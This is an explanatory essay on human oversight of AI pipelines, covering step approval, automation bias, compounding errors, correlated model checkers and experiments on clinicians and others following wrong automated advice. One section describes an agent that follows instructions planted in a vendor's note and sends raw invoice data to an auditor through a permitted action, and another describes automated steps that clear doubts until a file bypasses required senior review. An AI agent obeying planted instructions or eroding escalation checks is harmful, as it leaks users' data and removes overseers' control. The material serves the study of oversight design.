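# Human oversight of AI pipelines: when many small automated steps add up to an unreviewed decision

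## What step approval is and where it is used

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does, judge its decisions and can intervene. A common form is *step approval*, in which the system prepares an action and runs it only after a person has approved it. Programmers use it when they approve commands before an AI coding assistant runs them on their computers, and welfare staff have had to approve computer-drafted letters in much the same way. Step approval is meant to ensure that someone consents to each action, but it is less clear that it keeps people in control of the outcome of a long series of actions.

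### Eight approvals and one refusal

Suppose a bank uses software that processes applications in eight steps, and an employee has to approve each step. One applicant is a freelance translator who has earned about the same amount every year for a decade, but is paid at irregular intervals and moved house last month.

| Step | What the software produces | What the employee checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check identity | A match between passport and applicant | Is this the right person? |
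| 2. Read documents | A list of deposits from the bank statements | Are the figures correct? |
| 3. Classify income | The label "irregular" | Do the deposits vary from month to month? |
| 4. Flag possible fraud | A minor flag, because the statements carry an old address | Do the addresses differ? |
| 5. Compute a score | A low score, because of the label and the flag | Did the right inputs go in? |
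| 6. Match lending rules | The rule for low scores with irregular income | Is this the rule for that score? |
| 7. Draft a recommendation | "Refuse", citing the score and the rule | Does the draft report both correctly? |
| 8. Send the letter | A refusal letter | Are the name and address right? |

The answer is yes, eight times. The translator is refused, and nobody has asked whether a person with ten years of steady earnings is a bad risk.

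The employee at step 7 could ask that question, but the draft they have is short and follows correctly from a score and a rule. To disagree with it, they would have to go back to the bank statements and reopen step 3, which has already been approved, and the process doesn't require them to do that.

A *step* is one action or intermediate output in a longer task, small enough for someone to approve by itself. A *pipeline* is a chain of steps in which each uses what earlier ones produced. A *consequential decision* is one with serious effects on a person, such as refusing the translator a loan, ending someone's medical care or ordering a military strike. *Outcome review* is a person's judgement of the final result and of how the system reached it, with power to change the result. In the translator's case, a reviewer would open the whole file and ask whether the bank should lend.

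The bank's software might be a fixed program, or it might be an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as reading files or sending messages. Zhu and Cai (2026) stress in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a language model becomes an agent only when it is combined with a loop that feeds results back to it, an interface to other software, a record of the state of the task and a set of permissions. A model that writes "refuse" in a chat window does nothing to the translator, but the same model can send the translator a refusal if it has access to the bank's outgoing mail. Zhu and Cai also distinguish the party that gives an agent its task from the people affected by the consequences. The translator is only affected by the decision, so approval requests never go to the one person who would be sure to object.

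### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

People call most of these arrangements "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions with different purposes. In aviation, the human is there to prevent harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise grave actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. Someone using an agent today may serve all three purposes with one click.

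*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. Under step approval the process stops and waits, and the paper reserves "in the loop" for that case. A person "on the loop" watches a process that runs anyway and can interrupt it or change its result. An older scale of automation puts the two one level apart. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. The difference is larger than one level suggests, because if an employee falls asleep at the desk, the translator's letter waits if it needs approval but goes out if the employee can only veto it.

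Some people review an AI system's output only after it has taken effect. In the study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month project from 2026, tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave feedback on its answers. Such feedback can improve later answers, but the student who got a bad one has already read it. Under EU rules on online platforms, software can likewise make the initial decision about a post, and qualified staff get involved only afterwards, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) describes. Baum and Laux point out that delay alone does not make a review too late. If a bank holds its refusal letters for a meeting every Friday, the people at the meeting can still change them because no letter has yet taken effect.

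People can also limit what a system may do before it starts. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers who use agents set such limits, and also plan jointly with the agent, monitor it live and review its finished work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for setting limits in advance because constant intervention in single actions removes the autonomy people use agents for, and searching the logs for patterns may reveal a harm only after it has happened.

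No single approval point gives the reviewer a full view. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in its execution, while a person who sees every action may miss the one among hundreds that matters. They count a request that comes only after an irreversible action as notification, not control.

Being necessary to a process is also different from overseeing it. For Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared for the job and able to monitor consciously and intervene, so that the risks are substantially reduced. An employee who clicks "approve" on every file without judging any of them does not qualify. They also hold that oversight is always an outside role, so a person who both approves the steps and oversees them has two conflicting jobs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, sets a looser standard.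 Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An approver could meet that standard by reviewing carefully, but not by rushing. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent out automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management had set volume targets.

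Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which process is meant. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. A bank could likewise require approval for the letter but not for the score. "A human approves every refusal" would then be true of the letter but would mislead customers about the score.

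### Automation bias, approval fatigue and drift

The employee in the loan example was attentive throughout, but real employees get tired and trust computers. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice without verifying it or despite contradictory information, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Both occur readily in experiments. At the bank, an employee might make a commission error by accepting the label "irregular" for a nurse whose payslips show the same salary every month, or an omission error by overlooking a forged payslip because the fraud check raised no flag.

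Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, also distinguish two forms of the bias by what the person knew. In the weak form, the employee never opens the nurse's payslips, while in the strong form, the employee opens them, sees the steady salary and approves the label anyway. They apply the term only where contrary evidence was available, and they exclude mistakes by people whose workload was unreasonable. That exclusion seems right, because otherwise the term could be used to blame employees for a schedule that someone else set.

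*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with repeated approval requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompts repeatedly so that the agent can continue, and who stop looking closely at what they approve. One response is to ask less often. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes planned stopping points, with extra requests when the agent is uncertain or costs build up, and lets routine work run on its own.

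*Decision-support drift* is the gradual process by which people, and sometimes a whole office, can come to treat a system's advice as the decision. The EDPS describes this process without using the term. The advice a person sees often reflects a series of intermediate judgements that the system has already made. If the person accepts it mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated, which the EDPS calls "quasi-automation", a borrowed term. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

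This may not prove much, because the EDPS doesn't say how often officers followed the rating, and they may agree with it because they have studied the case and think it correct. A Polish example is stronger evidence. From 2014 to 2019, the public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In those offices, the algorithm's recommendation could become the decision even if the adviser didn't believe it was right. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to assume that the system is operating autonomously and to arrange oversight accordingly.

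### From control rooms to agents

Bainbridge (1983) raised these worries in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

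Taking over from an automated system requires skills that decay without practice and a sense of what the plant is doing. Operators of manual plants acquired that sense by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and it is unclear who will notice when the alarm breaks. A classic way to force attention was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

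Bainbridge thought another irony more serious. The computer is there because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must check its work. Nobody can follow its calculations in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why the operator should overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". If operators must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Otherwise an operator, like the employee at step 7 of the loan pipeline, cannot trace a disagreement back through the sequence of decisions to where it starts.

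Not all of this applies to approving steps. The half-hour limit is for people watching quiet displays, not for someone who gets eight requests per application. The "impossible task" is also more manageable in lending, since a loan officer with enough time can judge a loan, and Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The remark about the log applies best, because a person can also enter an approval without taking in what it records.

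Over the following decades, computers increasingly advised people as well as controlling machinery, and Skitka asks in a report's subtitle whether such a system is a decision aid or a decision maker. The overseer of a conventional prediction system had a single output to check, such as a risk score, but agents also take intermediate actions. Zhu and Cai list ReAct and Toolformer among the early components of agents. ReAct is a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, and Toolformer is a model that learned when to call on other software. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents built from such parts produce intermediate actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The overseer is usually also the user who wants the task finished.

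Anthropic has moved away from step approval as the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of proposed plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from August an automated check would replace most requests for single actions in new sessions on several subscription plans. It still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

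### What the evidence can contribute

Theory, experiments and usage records each give only partial evidence on whether approving each step keeps people in control of the outcome. Theory can show that a bad refusal can follow eight correct approvals, but not how often this happens. In experiments, researchers can show people a known error and count who stops it. This is hard to do with a bank's real files, where nobody has marked the errors in advance, but study participants usually have little to lose by being wrong. Usage records cover a large amount of ordinary work, but an approval rate alone does not show how many of the approved actions were harmful, and the records often come from the company that sells the product. Zhu and Cai accept such company documents as evidence of how a system works and how it performed in its maker's own tests, but warn that independent replication and complete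 totals are often missing.

Much of the evidence about consequential decisions affecting real people comes from disputes. Lawsuits can make internal documents public, including the targets staff had to meet, although a complaint alone gives only one side's account. A court can rule on which step legally counts as the decision without finding out whether anyone was paying attention. Investigations of military strikes cover settings where researchers cannot run experiments, but they often rely on unnamed sources whose accounts outsiders cannot check.

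## Why approving each step can miss the outcome

In the loan example, every approval was correct, but the refusal was still doubtful. Pipelines also go wrong when a step contains a mistake and the person approving it doesn't notice.

### Small errors add up

Suppose each step has the same chance e of being wrong, and the person who approves it stops a share c of the wrong ones. This share is the *catch rate*. An error then gets past any given step with probability e(1 − c). If errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another no more and no less likely, the chance that nothing gets past any of n steps is (1 − e(1 − c))^n. The chance of at least one uncaught error is therefore

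1 − (1 − e(1 − c))^n

The table applies this to steps that are wrong 1% of the time, using a low and a high catch rate from research on approving agents' steps.

| Catch rate | Risk over 8 steps | Risk over 50 steps | Length at which an uncaught error becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.7% | 39% | 69 steps |
| 13.6% | 6.7% | 35% | 80 steps |
| 89% | 0.9% | 5% | 630 steps |

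How much a reviewer helps depends a lot on how well they check. Catching about one error in seven hardly helps, while catching nearly nine in ten makes a long pipeline fairly safe from isolated mistakes.

The last column extends a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) for a system that works without a reviewer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* concludes that once such a system is right at nearly every step, a small further gain in accuracy lets it finish much longer tasks. Better review has the same effect. A reviewer who goes from catching 80% of errors to catching 90% halves the errors that remain, which roughly doubles the length of task the pipeline can complete.

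The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, and had them keep a running total as the words came up. Most models were almost perfect on the first step but got worse as they went on, and worse still when the researchers planted wrong answers in the models' earlier work. Earlier mistakes did not affect "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, so this problem may matter less with newer systems.

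At the bank, errors at different steps aren't independent, because the steps share data. If the software misreads a deposit at step 2, steps 3, 5, 6 and 7 can all inherit the mistake. In an extreme case, all 50 steps of a pipeline rely on one record that is wrong 1% of the time, and they make no other mistakes. Then only 1% of files contain an error, rather than the 39% expected if errors were independent. But each of those files contains 50 errors that are consistent with one another, so a reviewer who compares one step with the next will find no mismatch.

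Shared models cause a similar problem when a bank uses one AI system to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it passed wrong answers that it would also have given. Copies of a single model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The catch rate is therefore lowest for the mistakes that the system and its checker share.

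The formula also counts errors, not bad outcomes. A misspelt street name in the translator's letter is an uncaught error that changes nothing, so 39% is not the chance of a wrong refusal. A bad outcome can also occur without an error, as with the translator's refusal, which contained none for a reviewer to catch.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Steps that are each acceptable can together break a rule. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions that someone has planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent is allowed to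 send files, and the file name is unremarkable. A careful user could easily approve the request, and the auditor would then receive the data the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if the proposed action alone reveals it, as when an agent asks to send a file to a forbidden recipient. A *cumulative* violation is apparent only when a reviewer reads the action together with earlier steps. To find one, the reviewer needs the file's *lineage*, the record of the data and steps that went into it. In their system, a file inherits the lineage of everything the agent read to write it. This rule is deliberately cautious, so a sensitive source in a file's lineage doesn't prove a violation. The permitted totals would also come from the raw rows, so the reviewer needs to know whether the agent added the rows up or copied them.

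Something similar could happen to the translator. Suppose the bank has promised not to hold a recent move against anyone. The old address still counts against the translator, through the fraud flag and then the score, but the draft refusal doesn't mention it. The refusal can be traced to the move only through the score's lineage, and the employee at step 7 sees just the score.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that more accurate checks on single steps cannot solve this problem, because some rules concern a quantity that no single step contains. In one example, an insurer wants a manager to see any account with more than $250,000 in losses over five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the software correctly sends the account for an automatic quote. A later document adds a valid claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000, but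 the software has already applied the rule, and the step that adds the claim does not check the new total against it. The paper also mentions a loan application in which income, amount and debt each pass their own limit, but no step calculates the combined risk, which is high enough to require a referral.

In another of their examples, the automated steps remove the human review itself. An insurer requires a file to be escalated to someone more senior if it raises three or more doubts, and this file raises four. The software resolves an address mismatch, matches one loss to a claim already on file, and classifies a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Only one doubt remains, so the file goes through without escalation. Each judgement is defensible within its own step, but together they bypass a senior review that no step was authorised to waive.

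Kurady and colleagues, most of whom work for a software vendor, invented these cases to illustrate their argument and have no data on how often such things happen. The argument holds only when each check covers a single step, as it would if eight employees each approved one step of the translator's application. One employee who approves all eight steps has seen all the pieces and could in principle put them together. That employee would still have to remember the earlier steps and make the effort to connect them, but a better display might make this easier. In a user study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer forbidden actions when they could see the history.

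### Applicants the last reviewer never sees

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and software screens out 2,000 of them before anyone reads a file. If 5% of those exclusions are wrong, 100 people lose their chance of a loan, and the last reviewer never sees their files. That reviewer could judge the other 8,000 applications perfectly and still not help any of the 100. Someone may well have approved the screening as a single step, by clicking once to accept a rule or a list of 2,000 names.

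An experiment with research grants suggests how large such losses can be. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen 959 proposals that an Indian funding programme's selection committee had already judged. The committee had selected 323. The model excluded 175 of these, more than half, while a simpler keyword-based method excluded 68. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this loss. The model agreed with the committee on 72% of the proposals, but rejecting every proposal would have achieved 66%. The committee had selected about a quarter of the proposals the model excluded, so the 5% in the loan example may be too low.

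These figures depend on the set-up. The researchers added rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases, and another model or prompt might have done better. The committee's choices may also have been wrong. But Nagarajappa and colleagues could count the losses only because the committee had reviewed all 959 proposals. In ordinary use, nobody reads the excluded ones.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit by the firm Eticas, describes how Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shortlists candidates for employers. An analyst turns an employer's wishes into search terms, a commercial platform returns some of the candidate profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist from them. The agency doesn't record whom the search left out, and the vendor did not disclose to the agency or the auditors how the matching works. The analyst therefore has real discretion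 over the shortlist but no way to tell whether the search has dropped suitable people.

Lenders also face a problem statisticians call *selective labels*, because a bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that testing a credit model on approved applicants therefore misstates its accuracy for everyone who applies. In the 2012 LendingClub records used in *Hidden Tails* (2026), the online lender rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications, and nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. A bank could not work out the 5% in the example from its own files unless it also lent to some of the people its software would have excluded.

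### A probability becomes a fact

Step 3 of the loan pipeline labels the translator's income "irregular", which may be based on a probability of, say, 60% that it is unstable. The fraud flag at step 4 may rest on a similar probability. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 36%, but step 5 treats both as facts. The employee reviewing step 5 checks whether the right inputs went in, and approves the step because they did.

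Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this kind of loss *qualification attrition*. Assumptions, doubts and dissent disappear as an analysis passes from one contributor to the next, even if each does competent work, and the person who authorises the decision no longer has the information needed to question it. Hill argues that this can happen in a long report and be avoided in a one-page summary. The article is theoretical and presents no original data, but other researchers have measured parts of the process.

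Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had a language model summarise sections of 300 quarterly filings by large American companies to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether the outlook was good, bad or neutral, once from the full text and once from the summary. The judgement changed for 31.5% of the filings. It changed for only 7% when the models simply reread the full text, so most of the difference came from summarising. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back, the original judgement returned in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Models made all the judgements, so the study is better evidence of how one automated step misleads the next than of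 how a summary affects a person, such as a loan officer.

Repeated summarising does more damage than changing agents. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), agents left 300-character notes for their successors. A new agent with the complete record did about as well as one that had processed the events as they happened, so changing agents did not in itself reduce performance. For two of the three models, most of the loss (70% and 82% in the worst-affected tasks) came from agents writing notes based on earlier notes.

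Much the same can happen within one agent's work when its history grows too long and software replaces it with a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that the agent then cannot tell which entries were established and which were guesses, and treats them all as facts. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary. This figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often a summary misleads an agent.

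Approving each summary is a weak defence, because the approver can usually compare it only with the one before. Kurady and colleagues imagine a repeatedly summarised insurance application with five facts that call for caution, including a large past loss marked "under investigation". One summary keeps the amount but drops those two words. Each summary is faithful to the one before, but the final file contains only one of the five facts, and the underwriter reads it carefully and approves. This isn't automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because the underwriter had no contrary evidence to neglect. A more sceptical underwriter with more time would probably approve the same file.

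### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

If eight employees each approve one step of the translator's refusal, it is hard to say who refused the loan. Thompson (1980) described the same difficulty in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. This *problem of many hands* also matters before any harm occurs. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) observes that people who share responsibility for a harm are less likely to see that they do. An employee who sees the job as checking deposits has little reason to wonder whether the bank should lend.

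People are usually responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The employee at step 2 can truthfully say they didn't know what happened at step 6. Thompson is less willing to accept that excuse from the people in charge, because some patterns of failure are so common that any competent official should expect them, even without foreseeing the particular mistake.

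In some pipelines, no single step is responsible for the outcome. In the insurance example, the file starts with four doubts and the threshold is three. If two steps each remove one doubt, the file would still go to someone senior after the first step but not after the second. Kurady and colleagues point out that if the steps ran in the opposite order, the other step would be the one that crossed the threshold, so the blame would depend on scheduling.

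When something goes wrong, people often blame someone anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility falls on a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the water level, thought there was too much water, and shut off the backup pumps. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission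 stressed it too, although the commission also found that the problems were systemic.

Step approval can create both a problem of many hands, where too little blame reaches anyone, and a crumple zone, where too much reaches one person. While the loan pipeline runs, no employee thinks they are deciding on the loan. After the translator complains, the employee recorded as approving step 7 can be blamed for the decision. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the crumple zone, so they don't show how often this happens, but a company might find a record of approvals useful for shifting blame to an employee.

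Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the design of the process and for correcting it. At the bank, this would be someone whose job includes noticing that the bank keeps rejecting applicants with steady incomes because of the label "irregular". Thompson admits the irony that this adds more hands, though their duties are more precisely defined.

### When approving each step is enough

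Checking each small step still has advantages. An employee can check one deposit more reliably than a whole file, and a mistake corrected at step 2 can't spread to step 7. Someone who sees only the finished refusal has to find the mistake before they can fix it. Process supervision, which trains AI models with feedback on each step of their reasoning as well as or instead of the final answer, relies on the same advantage. But confirming every step means constant interruptions, and *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the timing of checks as a trade-off between those interruptions and having to redo the whole task.

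Splitting a long task into small steps can work very well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used fairly small language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. The system treats each move as a separate task and gives the model only the information needed for that move. It repeats the question until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. It also discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format, because a model that gets the format wrong may also have reasoned badly.

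In the worst case that Meyerson and colleagues analyse, the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99% and the winner needs a lead of two votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 9,800 steps. For the 50-step pipeline, that cuts the risk of an error from 39% to about 0.5%, much lower than with the reviewer with the 89% catch rate. With a lead of four votes, even the million-step puzzle would have only about a 1% chance of an error.

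Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step and the mistakes are not strongly correlated. If a model misreads the translator's bank statement for the same reason every time, more votes won't correct the error. The puzzle is also easier than lending in one important respect, because a sequence of correct moves is by definition a correct solution. Software did all the checking, so the result doesn't show how well a person would pay attention while approving a million requests.

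I expect approving each step to be enough when correct steps guarantee a correct outcome and the approver can see enough to judge whether each step is correct.

When a company pays fifty invoices, checking each payment is nearly enough to check the outcome, because if every payment matches its invoice, the total is right too. If there is also a limit on the total, the bank or company can build it into each request. Kurady and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day, and that makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270. If each request showed the day's spending so far, a reviewer could see from the third request alone that it would break the daily limit.

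Putting the check last can also work if the rule concerns a single quantity. It is harder when several quantities become final at different steps, and harder still when the rule requires judgement, such as whether a doubt is serious enough to count. A second model may give the same answer as the first on such questions. Whatever the rule, the approver can protect only the people whose cases reach the final check with the original evidence attached. The approver also needs the time and authority to reopen an earlier step.

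In the loan pipeline, steps 1 and 8 meet these conditions fairly well, since an employee can compare a passport with an applicant or a letter with an address. Step 2 also meets them if the employee has the bank statements at hand. Step 3 doesn't meet them, however carefully anyone checks it, because "irregular" is a correct description of the translator's deposits and the harm comes from what the bank later does with the word.

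## Experiments on people who check automated advice

The safety of a long pipeline depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured something close to this rate by giving people automated advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow it. Nearly all of these experiments test one judgement at a time, as if the employee at the bank saw only step 3, and most let participants examine the evidence themselves.

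### From the cockpit to the clinic

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others monitored the instruments themselves. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have, an explanation quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine.

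Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed the evidence across several fields, concentrating on systems that advise clinicians. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes the strict measure of automation bias they proposed. The measure counts only cases in which someone judges correctly at first and then changes to a wrong answer because of the advice, so it leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway.

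Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency about automation and uncritical acceptance of its advice to how people allocate attention. People have limited attention, and they can easily save some by checking less when a machine is usually right. If this is correct, telling employees to be careful will do little good while their schedule leaves them no attention to spare.

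### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

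| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is close to the catch rate, which may be a little higher because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still pick another wrong category. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same 12 images without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the AI system was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers.

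In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with prompts from a real AI product. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

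The same readers improved on cases where the AI raised a false alarm. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that their median specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Missing prompts may have done more harm because they gave readers nothing to inspect, whereas a false alarm points to a spot that readers can inspect and dismiss. All the readers did the round with AI second, so something else may have changed between the rounds. If the result holds at the bank, a forged payslip that the fraud check passes is more likely to mislead an employee than a flag on a genuine one.

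*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o, a current OpenAI model at the time. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

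The scores seem to average over all six cases, three of which came with sound advice, so the drop on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice the reported average. Only about 70% of physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors. The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled by flawed advice, but as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

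People defer to other people as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. In a pipeline, a colleague's earlier approval may therefore be as persuasive as the software's output.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied security decisions in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aeroplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could change their answer after seeing it, and did so in 23% of the rounds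 with advice.

People with some background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder and when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

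Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also did barely better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People with scores that low have good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so these switching rates are better evidence of how much people rely on advice than of how often they rely on it wrongly.

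In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure mistakes, they counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer from what they saw. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group.

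The cadets' training in military decisions and AI is one possible reason. They also identified aircraft better from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the other group's 52%, although the gap remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. Both groups resisted wrong advice far better than the radiologists did, perhaps partly because they had committed to an answer before the advice arrived.

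### What changes the catch rate

Expertise helps to varying degrees. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the scans had a harmless feature that the AI wrongly marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable when they read alone but only 23% with the AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings. In the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

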